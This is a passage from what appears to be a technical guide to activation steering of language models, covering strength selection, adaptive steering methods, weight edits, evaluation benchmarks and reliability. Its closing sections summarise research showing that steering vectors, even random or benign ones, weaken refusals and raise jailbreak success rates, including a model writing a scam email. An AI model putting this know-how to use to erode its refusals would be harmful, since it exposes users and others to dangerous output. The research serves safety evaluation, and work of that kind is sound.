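Most people find the strength by grid search. They choose a few values, generate answers to the same test prompts at each one, have people or another model score the answers, and keep the value with the best score. DwarfStar 4 comes with a script that generates the answers, and the example in its guide tries −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The run at 0 is useful for comparison because it shows how the model answers without steering.

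The score should cover the quality of the text as well as the trait. If it only counts cheerful words, it will be highest at a strength where the model writes little else. Guessing how a vector will behave at untested strengths is also risky, since Hewitt found that one vector can do quite different things at different strengths.

People who steer many layers normally use one strength for all of them. Testing every combination of separate strengths is impractical, since five candidate values across 32 layers give 5³² combinations, or about 2 × 10²². Even finding a single shared strength is slow, because the model has to generate full answers for each candidate. This search took Hsu and colleagues an average of about an hour per task for Llama 3.1 8B and nearly three hours for Llama 3.1 70B.

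The strength that works best on average can still be wrong for a particular prompt. In DS4's example, the answer about databases was already fairly full and gained only four words at a strength of 1. An answer about DNS, the internet's address book, went from 44 words to 171 at a strength of 2. The strengths differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the guide also links the larger change to how short the unsteered answer was.

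### Signs of too much strength

Repeng's published example prompts Mistral 7B for a one-sentence TV show pitch and applies the psychedelic vector at three strengths. At 1, the model writes a fluent sentence describing the show as "a wild ride through a world of vibrant colors". At 2.2, the pitch begins with a kaleidoscope of colours and gets as far as "oh-oh-oh, man!" before it breaks down into unreadable characters and a long string of the letter o. At −2.2, the model proposes a show about a journalist "who is always in the most serious and respectful way". This pitch is nearly normal, so its faulty grammar is easy to miss.

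According to DS4's guide, the strength is too high if the model becomes repetitive, ignores the prompt or starts to lose factual content. With the terse vector, a strength of −2 or −3 can make the model repeat itself on some prompts. Lost facts are probably the hardest problem to spot, because the text can stay fluent. A general test may also miss the damage. When Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and tested them on others, scores for following everyday instructions barely fell, but scores on some narrower tasks fell considerably more.

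Repetition may be so common because adding a steering vector at high strength makes different activations nearly identical. For example, the activations (0.5, 2, 1) and (0.5, −1, 2) have a cosine similarity of only 0.05. Adding v = (2, 0, 0) to both with a strength of 1.5 raises the similarity to 0.71, and a strength of 20 raises it to 0.997. At that point the model has almost the same activation whatever it has just written, so it is likely to pick the same token again. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and later layers may undo part of the addition, but at a high enough strength the added vector will still outweigh the rest of the activation.

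### Letting the context set the strength

A fixed strength has to work for every prompt. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FineSteer* that vectors meant to make a model refuse malicious requests also make it reject a large fraction of harmless ones. Several methods therefore adjust the strength based on the text.

The simplest method is an on/off switch. In conditional activation steering, or CAST, which IBM researchers presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, software adds the vector only if the model's activations meet a condition. A user can then set a rule, such as that the model should refuse whenever the prompt contains hate speech. The vector's strength is still fixed whenever it is applied.

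A later method, DSAS, varies the steering strength continuously instead of switching the vector on or off. Hsu and colleagues compared it with a fixed strength on 11 tasks and four models. With mean-difference vectors, the average accuracy of DSAS ranged from 2.1 points lower to 1.3 points higher, depending on the model. Varying the strength evidently doesn't make steering more effective by itself. But its main purpose is to leave unrelated prompts unaffected, which these scores don't measure because they come from prompts where the model was supposed to change.

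FineSteer also begins with a gate. Weng and colleagues collect prompts that need steering, such as known attacks, and use PCA to find the few directions along which their activations vary most. For a new prompt, they subtract the collection's average activation from the prompt's activation and calculate what share of the result's squared length lies along those directions. If the result is (3, 4, 0) and the only direction is (1, 0, 0), the share is 9/25, or 0.36. The prompt is steered at full strength unless its share would be among the lowest in the collection. Below that threshold, the strength drops quickly towards zero. This version of the gate needs no examples of ordinary prompts, whereas AlphaSteer, an earlier method, trains on 12,000 of them.

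FineSteer's second stage changes the vector itself. A wrong fact may need a different correction from a faulty inference, so Weng and colleagues sort the differences between good and bad responses into clusters and average each cluster to get a vector. A small trained network then mixes these vectors for each prompt, and another trained component adjusts the mixture. They report a 7.6% improvement over earlier methods on TruthfulQA with Llama 3. Both stages contribute to that figure, so it doesn't show how much varying the strength helps on its own.

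Hsu and colleagues' own method, CLAS, recalculates the strength for every token at every layer:

h' = h + (c·h + c₀)d

The direction d stays fixed, while training sets the constant c₀ and the list c, called the sensing vector. Suppose c is (0, 1, 0), c₀ is −1 and d is (1, 0, 0). For h = (0.5, 2, 1), the strength is 2 − 1 = 1, and the result is (1.5, 2, 1). For h = (0.5, 1, 1), the strength is 0 and nothing changes. The formula reduces to plain addition if c is all zeros, because the strength is then always c₀, and to projection if c₀ is zero and c equals −s·d.

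To train the sensing vectors, Hsu and colleagues used ten prompts per task with suitable answers, and adjusted c and c₀ by gradient descent to make those answers more probable, keeping the model's weights frozen. This training is much faster than a grid search because the model doesn't have to generate answers. The table shows their averages over the 11 tasks, using directions from a trained classifier.

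| Model | Accuracy with fixed strength | Accuracy with CLAS | Tuning time, fixed strength | Tuning time, CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 60 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 177 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 65 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 36 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

With mean-difference vectors, the gain from CLAS ranged from 1.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B to 13.2 on Qwen. The gain also depended heavily on the task. CLAS raised accuracy from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics, averaged over the four models, but only from 86% to 87.5% on shifting text towards positive sentiment. A fixed strength did slightly better than CLAS at refusing toxic requests and at producing pompous vocabulary. A fixed strength may therefore be good enough for the styles and attitudes that people most often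 steer.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the steering direction. On Qwen, CLAS scored 72.4% with a random direction at each layer, which is higher than a fixed strength scored with a proper direction. Much of the gain seems to come from the sensing vector, which is trained on finished answers, so CLAS is partly a form of fine-tuning. On the ten tasks where Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with LoRA, a fine-tuning method, CLAS scored higher on three of the four models, though by less than a point on Llama 3.1 8B.

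CLAS can also steer parts of the same output in opposite directions, which no fixed strength can do. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B fills in a three-field form with a copy of a text and two versions of it that have opposite sentiments. Using a single steering vector at each layer, CLAS pushes the two versions apart in sentiment and leaves the copied text and the format intact.

### What steering costs to run

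Generating one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion multiplications. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at all 32 layers takes about 131,000 additions, less than 0.002% as many operations. Projection and CLAS also calculate a dot product at each layer, which roughly doubles or triples the number of added operations but still leaves it very small. The software that intercepts each layer may slow the model down more than the arithmetic does.

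Steering vectors also take up little memory. DwarfStar 4's steering file holds 43 directions of 4,096 numbers each, or about 0.7 megabytes at four bytes per number. CLAS stores a sensing vector alongside each direction, so it needs about 1 megabyte for Llama 3.1 8B. The model itself takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Weng and colleagues describe FineSteer's computational overhead as minimal.

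Some adaptive methods need far more computation. Dyn, which Hsu and colleagues discuss, sets the steering strength by comparing the steered model's predictions with the unsteered model's. This requires two passes through the model for every token, which roughly doubles the computation.

### Writing a vector into the weights

Adding a steering vector v at every token with a fixed strength α is equivalent to making a small edit to the model. Many neural network layers end by computing Wx + b, where W is a table of weights, x is the layer's internal list of numbers, and b is a fixed list called the bias. Replacing b with b + αv adds αv to the output at every token, just as steering at that point does. Anyone can save the model with the new bias and run it without steering software.

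Many current models have no bias terms, but editing a weight matrix W can sometimes add the steering vector v instead. The product Wx is a sum of W's columns, each multiplied by one number in x. If one of those numbers is about 4 at every token, adding v/4 to the column it multiplies adds about v to every output.

Syed (2026) found in *A Bias in Disguise* that training can produce this trick without anyone building it in. The model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose repetition problem GPT-6 Astra also worked on, and it has no bias terms. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test, and scored 15.4%. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change would help most. Training between 140 and 139,750 weights, for two to nine minutes on one GPU, raised the score to between 39.0% and 45.5%. The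 changes were concentrated on the most nearly constant number in each of the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model instead matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those places.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

A more famous edit of the same model is also a form of steering, but with variable strength. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without ordinary training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% with a longer token limit. Takehi and colleagues present this as evidence that language models can read and write the weights of other networks directly.

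Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through the algebra. Astra's loop direction, u, is a mean difference rescaled to a length of 1. Astra used it to edit the columns of the final weight table in the FFNs of layers 15 and 19:

w' = w − α(u·w)u

This is the projection formula with a column w in place of the FFN's output. That output is a sum of columns, so editing every column this way has the same effect as projecting the output while the model runs, which is what DwarfStar 4 does. On practice problems, editing every column raised accuracy from about 9% to 33% at a strength of 1 and to 48% at 3, while a random direction gave 12.5%. Astra's final version edited only the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping, at a strength of 6, so a column that used to add 1 unit along u now subtracts 5. This version reached 55% accuracy.

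The edit therefore pushes the residual stream along one fixed direction, but the size of the push at each token depends on how active the edited columns are, so the edit isn't equivalent to a bias. ZhiW and colleagues at UC San Diego reach the same conclusion and call the edit a special case of context-dependent steering. They describe Astra as a clever researcher using existing techniques. They also improved on the edit by training a sensing vector to set the strength. Two of them, Hsu and Belkin, co-wrote the CLAS paper, so they have some interest in this reading, but Barry's algebra, published eight days earlier, gives the same formula.

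By Barry's account, Astra found the direction in 15 minutes but took about eight hours to choose which columns to change and by how much. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It finds the smallest change that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount while barely moving productive ones. Solving it took about a minute each time. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's. In the same test, the model scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Barry's edit and 50.9% with Astra's.

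The constant and variable pushes seem to help in different ways. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Syed measured 52.1% for Astra's edit alone and 62.2% after adding a half-strength version of the trained edit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and Syed's scored 39.5%. Astra's edit seems mainly to let Qwen finish work it could already do, since Astra couldn't meaningfully improve a small Gemma model that rarely loops. Neither of Syed's results shows that steering taught the model new mathematics.

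### Why keep the change at run time

An edited model is convenient to distribute because it runs in any program that supports the original. Editing the model makes sense for a repair like Qwen's, which users will probably always want. For most traits, it is better to keep the vector separate. A user can then change the strength between requests, combine vectors, or limit steering to certain parts of an answer, all with one copy of the model in memory. Saving each variant as an edited model would take gigabytes of storage, instead of a megabyte or less for a vector.

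Keeping the vector separate from the weights also helps with quantised models, which store each weight in only a few bits to save memory. A small change to a weight can disappear when the program rounds the weight to the nearest value it can store, but a separate vector can keep its full precision.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that fine-tunes a model once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the difference to the model's weights often generalises further than activation steering. But the method takes two training runs, and changing the strength means changing the weights again.

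## Testing whether the vector does what it should

A few good samples are weak evidence that a steering vector works. The model might have written something similar without it, and whoever picked the samples may have left out the bad ones.

### What a sound test needs

The test prompts should be different from those used to make the vector or choose its strength. If someone tries fourteen strengths and keeps the best, some of its lead is luck, and only fresh prompts will show how much. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40% of each set of questions to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the test. Using more test prompts also makes the measured failure rate more accurate. If a vector fails on 30% of all prompts, the rate measured with 100 prompts will typically be off by about 5 percentage points,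 and with ten prompts by about 14.

Each answer needs one score for the trait and another for the quality of the text. Simple classifiers can measure traits such as positive sentiment, and a language model can judge most others. The judge is worth checking against human scores on a sample of answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the scores from a panel of three judges correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 answers. The quality score should cover both whether the answer reads smoothly and whether it does what the prompt asked. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) also runs the steered model on general benchmarks unrelated to the trait, which can reveal side effects that the test prompts miss.

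These scores mean little without a comparison. The first comparison is with the unsteered model, because some prompts bring out the trait without steering. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper tends to produce a formal, academic tone. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) excluded such cases from its count of successes.

Another comparison is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and strength. It shows how much of the effect any push of that size would produce, which can be a lot. In Hsu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, random directions with trained strengths scored higher than a proper direction with a fixed strength. A single random vector may have an unusually large or small effect, so it is better to try several.

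Finally, the tester should ask the unsteered model for the behaviour in a plain prompt. If the prompt works as well as steering, there is little reason to make a vector.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared steering with prompting on a large scale. It covered 500 concepts from a list on Neuronpedia and steered two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. For every concept, the training set had 72 responses that contained it and 72 that didn't. The test used ten everyday instructions per concept, five to choose among 14 steering strengths and five to score the chosen strength.

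A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 has an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a response full of the concept gets 0 if it is gibberish.

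Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.894. A language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.615. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which trains its direction by gradient descent, scored 0.543. The ordinary mean difference scored 0.239, and the first principal component scored 0.105. Raising the strength made every steering method worse at following instructions.

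The mean difference was much better at detecting whether a text contains a concept than at steering, and was among the best methods for detection. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore steer poorly.

The benchmark's training examples may explain some of the mean difference's low score. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, while the model to be steered wrote the negative ones in reply to different instructions, so subtracting the averages would also capture differences between the two models. Many of the concepts are also narrow. Fan and colleagues, who decided against using the list for their own tests, give the example "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". However, prompting was tested on the same concepts.

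### FLAS overtakes prompting

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), that beat prompting on AxBench. The table gives scores for steering at layer 20. HyperSteer, an earlier network, produces a vector from a description of the concept. The mean difference has no score for new concepts because it needs examples of each one.

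| Method | Gemma 2 2B, concepts from training | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, concepts from training | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |

On new concepts, FLAS leads clearly on the smaller model but by only 0.022 on the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for its score on the smaller model extends about 0.05 either way, so the 0.022 lead could be due to chance.

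FLAS is a trained network, not a fixed vector. It takes a description of the concept in words, along with the current activations, and computes a small shift. After adding the shift, it computes another one from the new activations, and it does this three times in all:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Here c is the description, N is the number of steps, T is the overall strength, and kT/N is an input to the network that measures progress through the steps. If v were constant, the steps would add up to Tv, which is ordinary steering with strength T. Because the network recalculates v at each step, the shift can vary between tokens and change direction from one step to the next. With a single step, the smaller model's score on new concepts falls from 1.015 to 0.837, which is still above prompting but removes about 70% of the lead over it.

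The network for Gemma 2 2B has 97.6 million trained values, while a steering vector for that model has 2,304. Jin and colleagues trained the network on about 16,000 concepts, and it began to outperform prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Once trained, one network handles any concept a user can describe, at a single strength. FLAS shows that changing activations can work better than a prompt, but it isn't evidence that a vector averaged from contrastive pairs can do the same.

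### Why the average effect misleads

A higher average score can hide prompts on which steering lowers the trait's score. For example, if steering raises the score by 3 points on six prompts out of ten and lowers it by 1 point on the other four, the average still rises by 1.4 points.

Tan and colleagues looked for this in 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the trait. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results, using its slope as their measure of steerability. A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of strength adds 2 to the difference between the logits, and a negative slope means that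 the vector steers the model away from the trait. In several of the datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

The answer format accounts for part of this. Tan and colleagues made A the wanted answer as often as B in the training pairs, but the vectors still worked better for one letter than the other. The favoured letter was B in a dataset on corrigibility and A in one on self-awareness. In some datasets, the letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

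They also tested the vectors with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, which they had not used to make the vectors. Vectors that worked well in the original setting tended to work in the new ones, but the effect was weaker on average, especially for Qwen. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in both models, which suggests that success depends more on the trait and its examples than on the model.

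### Predicting failure from the training activations

If the examples matter so much, it might be possible to predict from their activations whether a vector will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun published online in February 2026, tests this on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun made each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of all the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. In Braun and colleagues' earlier comparison of seven prompt types, the share was between 29% and 43% for every type.

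How well the pairs agree helps predict how well the vector will steer. In the earlier worked extraction, the two differences, (2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 1), each have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with their average, (2, 0, 0). If the differences had been (2, 0, −6) and (2, 0, 6), the average would be the same, but the cosines would be only 0.32. Across the 36 datasets, higher average cosines came with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the effect went the wrong way. Calculating these cosines requires the examples and the model, not just the vector.

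Another warning sign is a vector much shorter than the differences it averages, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel out. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the vector's direction separated the positive activations more cleanly from the negative ones. In the worked extraction, the first number is 3 and 1 in the positive texts, and 1 and −1 in the negative ones. The averages are 2 apart, and the standard deviation within each group is 1, so the separation is 2 / 1 = 2.

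Collecting more pairs doesn't help much beyond a certain point. In most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. Agreement between pairs is more useful for comparing traits when the pairs are written the same way than for comparing different ways of writing them, where it can mislead. Pairs that all repeat the same instruction will naturally agree. When the contrast was in an instruction, ten pairs were usually enough to reach 0.95, but the resulting vectors steered no better.

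*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, from September 2026, extends the work to 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (s₊ + s₋)

The numerator is the squared length of the mean-difference vector. In the denominator, s₊ and s₋ are the variances of the positive and negative activations, summed over all their components. In the worked extraction, these three values are 4, 2 and 1, so the ratio is 4 / (2 + 1), or about 1.3. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across individual models. Agreement between pairs predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. A correlation of 0.76 means that the ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability, which is enough to rule out poor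 vectors early, but any vector that passes still needs to be tested.

The same study created artificial activations in which the direction of the trait was known. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector computed from the examples missed the right direction, not that the model can't be steered. However, the results on real models are only correlations, and all come from multiple-choice questions.

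*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this, because across 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between positive and negative activations had almost no relationship with how well the vector steered. But the size of the gap doesn't measure noise. Two sets of pairs with differences of (2, 0, ±1) and (2, 0, ±6) have the same average gap and differ only in scatter.

Another quick check is to see which words a vector favours using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an activation or direction in an earlier layer to get scores for words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that this measure correlated with how steerable different concepts were, at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. It also helped to choose the layer. The method needs a target token, so it suits a concept like "French" better than a trait such as sycophancy, which has no obvious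 word.

### Predicting failure as the answer begins

A vector can work on some prompts and fail on others, so Fan and colleagues looked for signs of failure after the model had started to answer. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using mean differences at 45 strengths and directions from classifiers at 18 strengths. This produced 1.42 million answers. GPT-5-nano labelled each one as successful, understeered (the concept was missing) or oversteered (the answer no longer made sense).

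Only 11% to 23% of the answers were successes, depending on the model and method. These figures cover every strength tested, including many that were far too low or too high, so they mostly reflect how narrow the useful range of strengths is. That range also varied considerably between concepts. With mean-difference vectors, success rates were 9% to 12% for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, and 21% to 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question.

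Their software lets the steered model write up to six tokens, then runs the same tokens through the model without steering and compares the two sets of activations at several layers. A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicts the outcome from this comparison. Fan and colleagues measured its accuracy with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the three outcomes. For mean-difference vectors, the score was about 0.8 on concepts from training and 0.72 on new ones. The first two tokens provided most of the information, and the direction in which the activations had moved was more informative than how far they had moved.

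The classifier recognised 87% to 93% of oversteered answers but mistook 20% to 37% of successes for understeering, so it is more useful for ranking strengths than for final evaluation. When the researchers generated full answers only for the most promising strengths, up to 20 per prompt, they reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search with about 11% as many tokens. The three models have at most 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this would work on larger ones.

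### Removing the sensitive part of a vector

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (October 2026), Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues try to repair the vector itself. They measured how a model's behaviour responds to small changes in the steering vector, using the probability of a suitable first token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, as a stand-in for behaviour. Most changes made little difference. In a few directions, which they call sharp, the response had high curvature, meaning that a tiny change could alter the output a lot, and in different ways for different prompts.

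The method uses 12 prompts to find the 15 sharpest directions, then subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along them. If the steering vector is (2, 0, 0.4) and the only sharp direction is (0, 0, 1), the cleaned vector is (2, 0, 0). This removes 0.16 / 4.16, or about 4%, of the squared length, and the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.98. In the real vectors, the subtraction removed 1% to 5% of the squared length. The procedure takes less than two minutes per layer on one GPU, and steering with the cleaned vector takes no extra compute.

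The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four traits, at three layers each, for a total of 36 combinations. In written answers, the cleaned vector beat the ordinary one in all 25 comparisons, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. At one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. On Qwen, an ordinary vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests cut the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vectors raised it to between 88% and 98%.

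A cleaned vector can do better than the ordinary one and still not work. On sycophancy, the ordinary vectors made the models less honest than they were without steering, and cleaning only made the drop smaller. Azizi and colleagues made each vector from 20 pairs, so cleaning may help less with vectors made from hundreds of pairs.

The improvement in written answers is better evidence for the method than the results suggesting that sharp directions reverse behaviour. Steering along sharp directions alone left the unwanted first token more likely than the wanted one on 53% to 100% of inputs. But random vectors did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, and this measure doesn't account for which token the model preferred before steering. Only the higher figures for sharp directions suggest that they are worse than random ones.

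### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score because the model only has to produce one letter. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that in ordinary use the vector has to work over a whole answer. A vector can pass a multiple-choice test and still fail on whole answers, or the reverse.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* compares multiple-choice and written answers for published contrastive activation addition vectors on two models. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards the refusing option but didn't increase refusal in written answers. The sycophancy vector didn't raise the multiple-choice score but made written answers more sycophantic. Only the hallucination vector worked in both formats.

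*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports these average scores for the target behaviour in written answers:

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | About 2.08 | 1.86 | About 2.08 |

Steering changes sycophancy as intended. But refusal falls and hallucination rises whether the steering strength is positive or negative. A vector that increases hallucination in both directions may just be making the model less accurate, which testing only positive strengths would not reveal.

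The study grouped its answers into 288 matched sets of three. Twelve sets included an answer that was still going after 4,096 tokens, and all of these answers came from Llama 3.1. The researchers removed the 12 sets before judging, so the scores in the table leave out some of the worst failures. A multiple-choice test can't detect answers that run on, because the model stops after one letter.

### Control and quality in summaries

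*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, Findings of EACL 2026) tested steering on summarisation, a common writing task. Thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarised chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. The researchers made vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity from 100 pairs each, and applied them at strengths from −5 to 5, usually to 250 texts per setting. They measured quality by how predictable and repetitive each summary was and how closely it matched a reference summary.

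Steering controlled the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries, but quality fell substantially at strengths above 2 in either direction. The first problem was invented facts that suited the trait, such as happy events that weren't in the source text. These were more common when steering sentiment than readability, presumably because a writer can simplify a text without changing its events. At higher strengths, the summaries turned into repeated words. Toxicity hardly appeared until the strength reached 2, when the text was already becoming incoherent. Quality fell less in larger models under strong steering.

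How steering compares with prompting depends on the size of the model. On a scale from −1 to 1, the smallest Llama's news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt. Asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. A steering vector raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, the two methods gave similar control, and prompting had almost no effect on quality. This fits with AxBench, where prompting scored higher than steering on a measure that penalises poor text.

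Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining steering with prompting. With a matching prompt, Gemma 3 12B needed a steering strength of 0.5 to move the average sentiment to about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The combination damaged the text more than steering alone at a given strength, particularly above 1. Its benefit is that it needs less strength, and at moderate strengths it gave the best balance of control and text quality.

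The researchers also tried switching the vector off for any token whose activation already showed more of the trait than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the control. They used only automatic measurements and warn that such metrics can miss subtle invented facts, so anyone who steers a model that summarises documents should compare some summaries with their sources by hand.

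## Unintended effects on safety and other behaviour

A steering vector can have its intended effect and also change other behaviour unintentionally. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes vectors made entirely from benign data. Some made a model more willing to comply with requests, and others kept its output in JSON, a format that software can read. The vectors also weakened the model's refusals, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) worked substantially more often.

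Steering one trait can affect another partly because their directions don't have to be at right angles. Suppose refusal lies along (0, 1, 0) and a formatting vector is (2, −0.5, 0), which gives a cosine similarity of −0.24. At a strength of 1, the formatting vector moves every activation 2 units towards the format and half a unit away from refusal. A model may now answer if it was already close to answering, but it will still refuse if it was certain to refuse before. *Steering Externalities* found that steering reduced the margin for refusal in real models. It made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the activations for harmful prompts closer to those for benign ones.

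### Losing refusals by accident

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive activation addition on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, steering usually changed the model's answer rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the same requests wrapped in simple, well-known jailbreaks, some vectors raised the rate by more than 30 points, with a maximum of 57, and others lowered it by up to 50.

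The name of a trait was a poor predictor of how its vector would affect refusals. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally weakened refusals, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems strengthened them. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Li and colleagues computed this direction as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Under one of the jailbreaks, the cosine similarity had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship.

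Even a small overlap with the refusal direction can affect safety. In Qwen 32B, lowering a steering vector's cosine with that direction by 0.1 was associated with about 19 more points of harmful answers per unit of steering strength, compared with about 13 points in the 7B model from the same family, so larger models may be more sensitive. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which instead pointed partly along the refusal direction, made Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests.

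Overlap with the refusal direction can't fully explain why steering weakens refusals, because random vectors also weaken them despite being almost perpendicular to that direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The first version of the paper reported that the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The revised version, presented at ICLR 2026, gives a lower range of 1% to 13%.

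They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into recognisable concepts. Features for harmless concepts such as "brand identity" were about as risky as random vectors. No feature worked on half or more of the 100 harmful prompts, and success on one prompt was a poor predictor of success on another. A vector that passes a safety check on a few harmful prompts may therefore still fail on others.

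### Does it happen at ordinary strengths?

The random vectors were very strong, at 0.75 to 2 times the length of an average activation at the same layer, which is enough to damage the text in some models. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish did not inflate the reported rates, but they are weak evidence about gentler steering. Korznikov and colleagues also found one failure at a provider's default settings. With the "brand identity" feature switched on in Goodfire's API, Llama 3.1 8B said it would not write a scam email and then wrote one. They had picked this feature because it was already known to weaken refusals, so the example shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

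*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) provides better evidence. Li and Kasneci steered three models towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, using ordinary mean-difference vectors at commonly used strengths. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over the three traits. The last three columns give results with a jailbreak that discourages the model from using the language of refusal.

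| Model | Plain request, strength 0.5 | Plain, 1 | Plain, 1.5 | Jailbreak, 0.5 | Jailbreak, 1 | Jailbreak, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 13.5 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 21.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 36.7 |

At a strength of 0.5, steering hardly affects plain requests, so someone running a steered model for their own use may never notice a problem. But jailbreaks become noticeably more effective even at this strength, and some users of a public chatbot will try them. Reversing the sign does not reliably fix this. Negative strengths mostly made the Qwen models safer under attack, but on Llama a strength of −1.5 raised the success rate of the same jailbreak by 13 points.

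### Effects beyond refusal

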